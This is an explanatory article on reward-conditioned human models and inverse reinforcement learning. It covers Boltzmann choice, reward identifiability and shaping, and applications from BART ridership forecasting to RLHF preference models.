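# Reward-conditioned human models: inferring what people want and predicting what they do

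## What a reward-conditioned human model is

A reward-conditioned human model takes a description of what a person wants and gives the probability of each action they might take. Roboticists use such models to predict where a pedestrian will walk next, or which object someone means to reach with a robotic arm. Companies that train chatbots use a very simple one to turn people's comparisons of answers into scores. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) use the term in this sense and point out that existing algorithms can invert any such model to infer rewards from observed behavior.

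The model therefore has two uses: predicting people's actions from what they want, and inferring what they want from their actions. The study of how to make that inference from observed sequences of actions is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A model that predicts well doesn't necessarily infer well, or vice versa. For example, someone who drives the slow road every morning may love the view, or may never have found the fast road. Both explanations predict tomorrow's drive equally well, but a navigation app should suggest the fast road only if the second is true.

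### States, actions and values

Most of the literature places the person in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of someone making a series of choices in a partly random world. A *state* s is everything about the situation that affects what comes next. For a driver, this is the junction she has reached and the traffic around it. An *action* a is something she can do in that state, such as turning left. *Transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, a left turn may lead to an open road nine times in ten and to a jam the tenth. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines the process as "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

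A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each combination of state s and action a, representing how much the person wants it. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². (Economists often write β for the discount factor, but here β has another meaning, explained below.) A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

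What a person should compare when she chooses is the *Q-value* of each action, the total discounted reward she can expect after taking it. Suppose a turn costs the driver 2 units of annoyance now and leads, one step later, to a riverside stretch worth 5, after which nothing more happens. With γ = 0.9 the turn has a Q-value of −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. Its immediate reward is negative, yet it beats any alternative worth less than 2.5 in total. In general

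Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of being in state s′. That value depends on how the person will behave from there on, and modelers differ about this. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) uses optimal Q-values, which suppose that the person makes the best choice at every later step. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, work with "soft" Q-values, where V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions. That version suits a person who will go on choosing a little noisily.

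### The definition and the Boltzmann formula

People want different things, so the human model adds a *reward parameter* θ, the number or numbers that pick out one reward function from a family of candidates. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a small quadcopter flies around a walking person, and θ is the spot in the room she is heading for. θ can also be a set of weights on features such as time and comfort, or all the weights of a neural network. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* has only eight candidate reward functions, and the robot initially considers them equally likely.

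The model is π(a | s; θ), the probability that a person with reward parameter θ takes action a in state s. Hong and colleagues write it as a map, π: Θ × S → Δ(A), from a reward parameter in the set Θ and a state in the set S to a probability distribution over the actions in A. The model is reward-conditioned because it takes θ as an input along with the state, whereas an ordinary policy takes only the state.

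The usual choice for π is *Boltzmann rationality*, also called noisy rationality, which has its roots in the mathematics of choice of 1959:

π(a | s; θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)),

or, for short, π(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)). Each action gets a weight that grows exponentially with its Q-value, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every Q-value changes nothing, so only differences count. When there are two actions and one leads by d, the person takes the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

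The *rationality coefficient* β sets how closely choices follow value. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the person picks the better action with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.731 at β = 1 and 0.953 at β = 3, and the probability approaches 1 as β grows. Fisac and colleagues prefer to treat β as a measure of confidence in the model, so a low β means that the model explains this person's movements badly, whatever her state of mind.

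Their quadcopter example uses a concrete Q-value. For a walker at position x who takes a step u toward a goal g, it is −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖, or minus the length of the step, minus the distance left to the goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), which concerns robots that help a person steer, uses a simpler exponent containing only the reward of the next movement, which is progress toward the goal minus a penalty for effort. Both formulas measure distance in a straight line, so someone who steps around a coffee spill looks less rational than she is. Fisac and colleagues use this case to show why a robot should lower its β when its predictions start to fail.

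The model π is an assumption about how the person acts. Hong and colleagues write π* for how the person really acts and π̃ for the model the learner assumes. They note that in practice π̃ is often the Boltzmann formula, while π* includes human biases. A mismatch between the two is called *misspecification*.

### Prediction and inference for one commuter

For example, a commuter might value either speed or scenery, so the reward parameter θ has two possible values. An observer doesn't know which she values and assigns each a probability of 1/2. Route A's reward is higher by 1 if she values scenery, and route B's is higher by 1 if she values speed. The example uses β = 1.

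An observer who already knows θ can compute predictions directly from the formula. The commuter takes her preferred route with probability 0.731 and the other with probability 0.269.

If he does not know θ, he can learn about it from what she does. Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) ∏ π(a_t | s_t; θ).

Here p(θ) is the belief before any observation, and each observed action a_t multiplies the belief in θ by the probability that a person with that θ would take that action. Suppose the commuter takes A on Monday and again on Tuesday. Someone who prefers scenery does this with probability 0.731² = 0.534, and someone who prefers speed does it with probability 0.269² = 0.072. The two priors are equal, so they cancel, and the probability that the commuter prefers scenery is 0.534 / (0.534 + 0.072) = 0.881. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) calls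 the human model an "observation model" when it is used this way. The action is a measurement of the hidden θ, and π specifies how noisy that measurement is.

To forecast Wednesday, the observer averages the predictions for each θ, weighted by how much he now believes in it:

p(a | s, data) = Σ_θ π(a | s; θ) p(θ | data).

That comes to 0.881 × 0.731 + 0.119 × 0.269 = 0.676 for route A. If she keeps taking route A, the numbers change as follows.

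| Mornings on A so far | Probability that she values scenery | Forecast of A for the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.728 |

The observer's belief that the person prefers scenery approaches certainty, but the predicted probability of choosing A never exceeds 0.731, because at β = 1 even someone who loves scenery fails to choose A on roughly one morning in four. Such a person would choose A 20 mornings in a row with a probability of about 0.002. An observer who saw that should conclude that β is wrong or that the model leaves something out. With θ and β fixed, the Boltzmann formula makes each morning's choice independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution drops this assumption.

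One remedy is to infer β along with the wishes. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui et al., 2026) does this for people whom a robot must steer around. In its running example, a shopper walks through a grocery store, the possible goals are the locations of the items, and β may be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The program starts by giving every pair of goal and β the same probability, then updates these probabilities with each step the shopper takes. To predict further ahead, it draws a pair from the posterior, draws an action from π, moves a simulated shopper and repeats. A graphics processor runs thousands of these simulations in parallel, which lets the program update its forecast 125 times a second.

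Many IRL algorithms don't compute a posterior. They keep only the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ under which the recorded actions were most probable, because, as Hong and colleagues explain, this scales better to large problems than full Bayesian inference. For the commuter, this means settling on scenery after one trip and immediately predicting A with probability 0.731. In the long run this prediction matches the Bayesian one, but after two mornings it is overconfident.

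How quickly a posterior sharpens with real people depends on the task. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports a test on 194 recordings of people moving a cursor toward one of several targets. The Bayesian model picked the right target in 74.6% of cases a quarter of the way along the path, 91.2% halfway and 98.7% at three quarters. The conditions were favorable, because the list of targets was known in advance and the researchers had set β (to 10) and the other parameters using 1,968 recordings whose targets they knew.

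### When a road closes

A simpler way to forecast the commuter's choice is *behavior cloning*, which trains a model to reproduce recorded actions without representing any reward. After two recorded mornings on A, a cloned model will forecast A for Wednesday with near certainty. As long as the roads stay the same, this may well be the better forecast, and it surely is if she drives by habit.

Suppose the city closes route A on Tuesday night, leaving B and a third road, C, which nobody has ever seen her take. C is a bit prettier than B but much slower, so it scores 0.5 higher than B for someone who values scenery and 1.5 lower for someone who values speed. The closure changes the transition probabilities and therefore the Q-values, but not θ, so the observer can recompute her choice probabilities. She takes C with probability 0.622 if she values scenery and 0.182 if she values speed. With his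 beliefs from Tuesday night, he forecasts C with probability 0.570, compared with 0.402 if he had never watched her. Seeing her take A on two mornings therefore helps him predict whether she will take C, while a bare record that she takes A would not help him predict her choice between B and C.

Hong and colleagues say the reason to infer a reward is that we don't always know which environment we will need it in. Laidlaw and Dragan add that, in practice, cloning needs a lot of data from the specific environment, while a reward with few parameters can be inferred from a small amount of data and tends to carry over to new settings.

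This advantage, however, depends on the observer knowing how C scores on speed and on scenery. A cloned network trained on many drivers and many roads, with the features of each road as input, might also have made a decent guess about C, so the gap between the approaches narrows as the training data become more varied. Laidlaw and Dragan also warn that with a very flexible reward function, the reward-based method becomes equivalent to imitation and loses its advantage. Replanning can magnify mistakes too. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments, a small error in the inferred reward leads to a large difference in performance.

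### Reward models and return-conditioned policies

Machine learning has other objects with confusingly similar names. The *reward model* behind a chatbot is a function r(x, y) that gives a score to a response y to a prompt x, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines it. On its own it gives no probability for anything a person might do. A human model comes in during training, in the procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developers assume that

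P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

This is the commuter's formula with two responses in place of two routes. The developers then look for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, the comparisons can determine only differences between scores. In the terms used above, the reward model is the reward function and the logistic formula is the human model, though a crude one. Horter, Markham and colleagues observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) that developers typically hold β constant, which treats every departure from the true preference as random noise. Horter and colleagues instead lower β for comparisons in which a language model detects a likely cognitive bias, so that those comparisons count for less.

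A *reward-conditioned policy*, by contrast, chooses an artificial agent's actions from the state and a specified amount, Z. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) train an agent with such a policy, π(a | s, Z), where Z is either the total reward the agent should collect (the return) or how much better an action is than the agent's average in that state (the advantage). The agent acts, the program records how much reward followed each action, and supervised learning fits the policy to predict the action from the state and Z. Bad runs are useful too, because they are correct examples of how to get a bad result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea with the kind of neural network that underlies language models. In one demonstration, they trained it only on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step that didn't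 reach the goal. When they conditioned it on the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths.

The reward function in this work stays fixed, and Z sets how much reward to obtain. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result as a family of policies with one member for each target return. A reward-conditioned human model instead has one policy for each set of wishes. A return-conditioned policy asked for a 30-minute commute should produce one, provided the data contain something similar. But inverting it to interpret a commuter's behavior could at most give an estimate of how much reward she is collecting under the chosen reward function, not whether she wants speed or scenery.

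Another difficulty is that a gamble that paid off looks in the records like a way to get a high return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that in random environments, asking for a high return favors actions with a small chance of a very good result over actions that are good on average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists the same weakness among the approach's known limits. A Q-value is an expected return, so it already weighs good outcomes against bad ones.

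*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) comes closest to the human model in form. Its policy π(a | s, ψ) takes a reward specification ψ, such as the relative weights on making progress and saving effort, so ψ plays the role of θ. The agent gathers experience under one main reward, stores the reward components separately, and also learns from the same experience rescored under other weights. On 23 simulated control tasks, this improved performance on the main task by around 10%. However, the policy describes how a trained agent pursues ψ. It could serve as a human model only to the extent that people act as that agent does, and checking this would require records of human behavior.

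## Inferring preferences from choices: from 1959 to the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms

The Boltzmann formula entered the study of human choice through psychology. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce assumed that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. On this assumption, a commuter who drives twice as often as she takes the train will keep that ratio after the city adds a ferry. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Writing the weights as exp(βQ) gives the Boltzmann formula.

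The assumption fails when options are nearly identical. Suppose half the commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its fleet blue. With three options, Luce's rule predicts that only a third of the commuters will drive, although the new color gives drivers no reason to switch. The plain Boltzmann formula has the same weakness.

Luce's rule also doesn't explain why someone with stable preferences chooses differently from one day to the next. In 1973 the economist Daniel McFadden built a theory of choice on one possible explanation, that the person sees things the observer doesn't.

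### Softmax choice from unseen shocks

Suppose a person's total utility for each action a is Q(a) + ε(a). The observer can model Q(a), but only the person sees the shock ε(a), which might come from rain or an errand on the way. She always takes the action with the highest total utility, so her choice isn't random from her own point of view.

To get the Boltzmann formula, assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)). The scale σ sets how large the shocks are. Action a wins with total utility x if its own shock equals x − Q(a) and every other total falls below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others gives

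(1/σ) · exp(Q(a)/σ) · exp(−x/σ) · exp(−S exp(−x/σ)), where S = Σₐ′ exp(Q(a′)/σ).

Integrating over all x gives exp(Q(a)/σ) / S. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ, so a small β means large unseen shocks.

The commuter who loves scenery took the ugly route about one morning in four at β = 1. In McFadden's account, the ugly route was the better choice for her on those mornings because of something the observer missed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this with the usual account in machine learning, where the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices. The two accounts give the same probabilities, so no amount of choice data can show which is right.

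### A forecast for a railway that did not exist yet

McFadden's models scored a way of traveling by its attributes, such as time and cost. That makes it possible to forecast demand for something nobody has used, much as the observer in the road-closure example could forecast the use of road C. In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), and McFadden set out to predict its ridership. As he recounts in the transport magazine ACCESS (2002), his team surveyed travelers in 1972 and 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

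| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Outcome | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. A commentator in ACCESS (2016) adds that BART's management expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

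The BART figure makes the model look somewhat better than it was. The model overpredicted bus use by more than a fifth and underpredicted how many people would drive alone. The official forecasters may also have had bad luck with their inputs. *BART's First Five Years* (1979) attributes the low ridership partly to optimistic predictions and partly to the shortcomings of the service, and forecasters who expect better service than the railway delivers will overestimate ridership even if they understand perfectly what commuters want. Still, the difference between 6.3% and 15% is large, and the test was hard because BART was a new option. The test covered only the model's predictions, and nobody could check whether commuters valued time and money as the model supposed.

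### Rust's nested fixed point

A choice of how to get to work can be considered on its own, but many choices change what the person will face later. In 1987, John Rust extended McFadden's approach to such choices by studying Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace a bus's engine. Replacement was expensive but reset the mileage to zero, while keeping the engine meant paying upkeep costs that grew with the mileage. The unknown θ consisted of the replacement cost and the rate at which upkeep costs grew, as Zurcher weighed them.

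The person now knows today's shocks but not tomorrow's, so she has to value a future state before seeing its shocks. With Gumbel shocks shifted to average zero, the expected value of the best option is V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a)). Substituting the definition of Q gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]).

At β = 1, a state with two options worth 0 each has a value of log 2 = 0.693, because the person can take whichever option has the better shock. V appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution. Repeatedly computing the right side from the latest guess for V converges to that solution.

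Rust's estimation method, the *nested fixed point algorithm*, puts one loop inside another:

1. Pick a trial value of θ.
2. In the inner loop, solve the soft Bellman equation for that θ, which gives the Q-values and the probability of each action in each state.
3. Multiply the probabilities of all the recorded choices to get the likelihood.
4. In the outer loop, change θ in the direction that raises the likelihood, and go back to step 2.

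The inner loop takes a lot of computation. Rawat and Rust estimate that each step of Newton's method, the standard choice, takes work roughly proportional to the cube of the number of states. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a faster method, which estimates the choice probabilities directly from the records and uses them to calculate the Q-values. This avoids solving the problem again for every θ but adds statistical noise.

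The derivation also assumes that, once the state is known, a shock in one period carries no information about the next period's shock. A sore back that lasts all week violates this assumption. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and say the main reason for it is computational convenience.

### Russell's question and the zero reward

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning. He asked which reward function an agent is optimizing, given a record of its behavior and a model of its surroundings. Control theorists already had a version of this question. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal decisions.

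Andrew Ng and Russell published the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms in 2000. One of their examples was the foraging bee. Biologists had modeled its reward as nectar, but a bee may also care about distance, wind and predators, and nobody knows in advance how much each of these matters to it.

They assumed an agent that always takes the best action and a reward R that depends only on the state. The observed action in every state must then have a Q-value at least as high as any alternative. In matrix form this is

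(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where P* holds the transition probabilities under the observed actions and Pₐ those under action a. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹ R lists how much each state is worth if the agent goes on behaving as observed. The first bracket compares where the observed action leads with where action a would lead.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, as does any other constant, because every action is then equally good. Excluding these degenerate cases still leaves many possible rewards. For example, if a bee always flies from the heather to the clover and stays there, then with γ = 0.9 the clover is worth 10 R(clover) and the heather R(heather) + 9 R(clover). The condition reduces to R(clover) ≥ R(heather), so we can infer from the bee's flights only that the clover's reward is at least as high as the heather's.

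To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell's program maximizes the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best actions, with a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty λ on their absolute values. For the bee, the total margin is 1.8 times (R(clover) − R(heather)). With a cap of 1, the program returns +1 for clover and −1 for heather if λ is below 1.8, and zero for both if λ is above 1.8. The bee's choices determine only the order of the rewards, so their exact values depend on the analyst's settings.

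The method also handles inconsistent behavior poorly. If the bee sometimes leaves the clover for the heather and sometimes doesn't, both actions would have to be optimal in the clover, and only equal rewards fit that behavior. Rawat and Rust report similar objections from later researchers, who turned to probabilistic models such as maximum entropy IRL. That model arrives at the Boltzmann formula through a different derivation.

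### Feature matching

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed that an apprentice does not need the true reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a). For a driver, the features could be time in the fast lane and time spent tailgating. The expected total reward of any policy is then θ · μ, where μ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy.

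Suppose the expert's μ is (8.0, 0.2) and the apprentice's is (7.9, 0.3). The distance between them is about 0.14, so the two drivers' total rewards differ by at most that much for any weight vector of length 1 or less. The apprentice therefore does nearly as well as the expert, whichever of these weight vectors describes what the expert wants.

Their algorithm finds such an apprentice in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a noticeable lead. In a driving simulator, the algorithm reproduced several driving styles from short demonstrations, including that of a driver who tried to hit other cars.

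The weights from the last round may differ from the expert's. The guarantee still holds as long as the apprentice drives on the same road, but not on a different road, because the matched feature counts no longer apply there.

### What each field wanted the reward for

Economists wanted to forecast what people would do under untried policies, and whether those policies would make people better off. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been high and have varied too little for anyone to extrapolate from past changes. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would respond to other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut emissions. If the estimated reward were wrong, these predictions would be unreliable, even if the model reproduced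 every recorded purchase.

Ng and Russell wanted to model how animals and people learn, and to build machines that perform well in a given domain. For the second aim, the reward has to produce good behavior, and whether it matches the demonstrator's wishes is less important. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of serves this second aim. Researchers at Google fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

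The distinction matters less once a machine has to work in a new environment. Cao and colleagues argue that predicting behavior in a changed environment requires knowing the specific reward people face. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change whenever policy changes.

### Why one behavior fits many rewards

Assume now that the human model is exactly right. The observer knows β, γ and the transition probabilities, and has unlimited data. (When the human model itself is unknown, there is a further ambiguity, which researchers took up from 2015.) The choice probabilities then reveal

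log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)),

so they fix the differences between Q-values in each state and nothing more. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n unknowns are left over, one for each state.

Cao and colleagues give the complete set of solutions. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward fits the observed policy with v as its soft value:

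r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The freedom to choose v is known in reinforcement learning as *potential-based shaping*, after a 1999 result by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. The agent in effect gains an amount on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so over a whole trajectory all the added terms cancel except the first, −Φ(s₀). That term is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent's choices stay the same.

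A perfect decision-maker's choices reveal less about its reward than a noisy one's. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which changes to a reward leave each type of behavior unchanged. Optimal behavior shows which action is best in a state, while Boltzmann behavior also shows by how much, because how often the worse action is chosen depends on the gap in value. This extra information is only as reliable as the assumption about the noise. If β is unknown, the gap is known only in units of the noise, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

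### A reward that only copies

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest solution. With β = 1, it is r(s, a) = log π(a | s), the logarithm of the observed choice probability. Substituting V = 0 into the right side of the soft Bellman equation makes the future terms vanish, leaving log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. The soft value is therefore zero in every state, so Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) and the Boltzmann formula returns π(a | s) exactly.

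But the transition probabilities enter the equation only by multiplying V, which is zero, so changing them does not change the solution. The model therefore predicts the same behavior in every environment that offers the same actions, which makes it behavior cloning in the form of a reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward maximizes the likelihood when the analyst puts no restriction on the rewards, so better data or a better optimizer would not rule it out.

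For example, a driver reaches a junction where road A leads to a riverside car park and road B leads to an industrial estate. Turning onto either road gives no reward. Parking by the river gives a reward of 1.11, parking at the estate gives 0, and the trip then ends. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, A has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 and B has a Q-value of 0, so she takes A with probability 0.731. The city then reroutes both roads so that A leads to the estate and B leads to the river.

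| Reward function | Turn A | Turn B | Park by river | Park at estate | Forecast of A before | Forecast of A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Log-policy | −0.313 | −1.313 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Half on the turn, half on the river | 0.5 | 0 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 |

All three rewards fit her original behavior perfectly, so no record of her driving before the change could distinguish them. After the change, they imply different preferences between the roads. The log-policy reward places value on turning onto A, but she actually likes the river.

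This is consistent with the 1999 result that shaping is harmless in every environment. In that result, the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it changes when the transitions change. A reward of the form r(s, a) instead includes each action's average bonus under the old transitions, which stays the same when the transitions change.

Rewards that depend on the next state, r(s, a, s′), create a separate problem. Suppose a left turn leads to an open road nine times in ten and to a jam the tenth. A driver who gets +1 from the open road and −9 from the jam has an average reward of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as a driver who cares about neither, so the two behave identically. If roadworks make the jam as likely as the open road, the first driver's average falls to −4 and the second's stays at 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. For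 any state and action whose transition probabilities change, and for any number, some reward fits all the original behavior and has that number as its average under the new probabilities. The result does not hold for rewards of the form r(s, a), which don't vary with the next state.

### Fixing one reward in every state

The data leave one free number per state, so one more fact per state resolves the ambiguity. Economists usually supply it as an *anchor action* whose reward they claim to know. The anchor is often doing nothing or leaving the market, with a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid installments. In that study, the anchor is to stop reading.

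*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the method so that the analyst can fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of choosing a single reference action. In medicine, for example, that average could come from historical outcomes under standard care. The procedure first estimates the choice probabilities by ordinary classification, then solves a linear equation for the rewards.

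Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", and the junction example shows why. An observer who correctly fixes turn B at 0 and the two parking rewards at 1.11 and 0 will find that turn A is worth 0. If he has no information about parking and sets both parking rewards to 0, which looks neutral, he will find that turn A is worth 1. His model will still fit every recorded trip, so the original data cannot reveal the error, but its forecast after the rerouting will be wrong.

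### Restricting the family of rewards

Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward. If r depends only on time and cost, with one weight for each, a policy observed in many states usually gives more than enough equations to find both weights. McFadden's BART forecast relied on this kind of restriction. However, omitting a feature, such as the wish to read on the train, can distort the weights on the included features.

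Restricting the reward to depend only on the state, not on the action, can also help. Rawat and Rust report that Justin Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that their algorithm then recovers the reward up to a constant, provided that transitions are deterministic. In one test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. Training on the learned reward produced a new crawling gait, while a method that imitates behavior failed completely. But people often care about the actions themselves, including their cost and effort, and then the proof doesn't apply.

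Deadlines are a less obvious source of information about rewards. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied deterministic problems in which the person has a fixed number of steps left and the reward doesn't change over time. At the last step, only a known final payoff remains, so the choice depends on immediate rewards alone. Earlier choices also depend on future rewards, so comparing them with the last choice separates the effects of immediate and future rewards.

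This works only if the environment lets the person mix her steps in enough ways. In the version Cao and colleagues prove, watching d + 1 steps is enough if the person can stay put in the starting state and can reach every other state from it in at most d moves. It fails in a strictly alternating environment. For example, if a worker is at home and at the office on alternate days whatever she does, adding c to every reward at home and subtracting c/γ from every reward at the office doesn't affect any of her choices.

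Asking people to compare behaviors can also reveal information about their rewards that observing them does not. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behavior determine the reward of every possible transition. The fragments must include single steps and empty fragments, so that people can compare a step with no step at all. If people compare only complete trajectories from the initial state, much of the shaping ambiguity remains.

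### Watching the same person in several environments

The junction is easy to solve if the observer sees the driver both before and after the rerouting. Before the change, the log-odds of her taking A equal the appeal of turn A over turn B plus 0.9 times the advantage of the river over the estate. Afterwards, they equal the same appeal minus 0.9 times that advantage. She takes A with probability 0.731 before and 0.269 after, so the log-odds are +1 and −1. Adding the two equations shows that neither turn is more appealing than the other, and subtracting them shows that the river is worth 1.11 more than the estate.

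Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing a person with one fixed reward in two environments, or at two discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a simple way to understand this condition. Identification fails if shaping a reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another potential in the second. Such coincidences are rare when enough actions lead to different places, because there is one equation for every state and action but only two unknowns per state.

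Even weaker conditions are enough for the reward to transfer. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the same setting, and Rawat and Rust credit it with proving that linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified.

In practice the environments have to differ by a lot. Suppose that the city, instead of rerouting the roads, only makes A lead to the estate one time in twenty. The probability that the driver takes A falls from 73.1% to 72.1%. For that gap to be twice its standard error, the observer needs about 16,000 mornings under each condition, compared with fewer than ten for the full swap. Cao and colleagues make the same point using linear algebra, noting that solving the equations can greatly magnify estimation errors even though the solution is unique.

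The driver must also know about the change. If she hasn't heard of the rerouting, she keeps taking A with probability 0.731. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she likes the turn and doesn't care about the river. His model then fits her choices in both environments perfectly, even though both conclusions are wrong. Economists rule this out by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about the transitions match the real probabilities.

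Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their program goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each new demonstration in the environment where behavior depends most on aspects of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across the available environments from acting on the inferred reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In a new environment, aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal can cause further error, which more demonstrations don't reduce.

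They tested this with simulated experts in small artificial worlds. After 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments, the worst loss on 1,000 new environments was 0.136 with the two-phase program, 0.126 with a variant that skips the first phase, and 0.196 when the program took the environments in turn. With all 100 demonstrations from a single environment, IRL had a loss of 0.244, even though its human model was exactly right. Plain behavior cloning, which copies the behavior without inferring a reward, did better, at 0.200.

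In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active selection without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same to her. However, the simulated experts followed the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and their rewards were linear in known features, so it is unclear how much active selection would reduce the number of demonstrations needed from real people.

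### Predictions that survive

Some predictions don't require knowing which reward is the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, as long as the transitions and γ stay the same, all the rewards that fit the behavior give the same difference in value between any two policies. For the driver, always taking A has a value 1 higher than always taking B under both the true reward (1 against 0) and the log-policy reward (−0.313 against −1.313). An assistant that only has to recommend the best road in the present city could use either reward.

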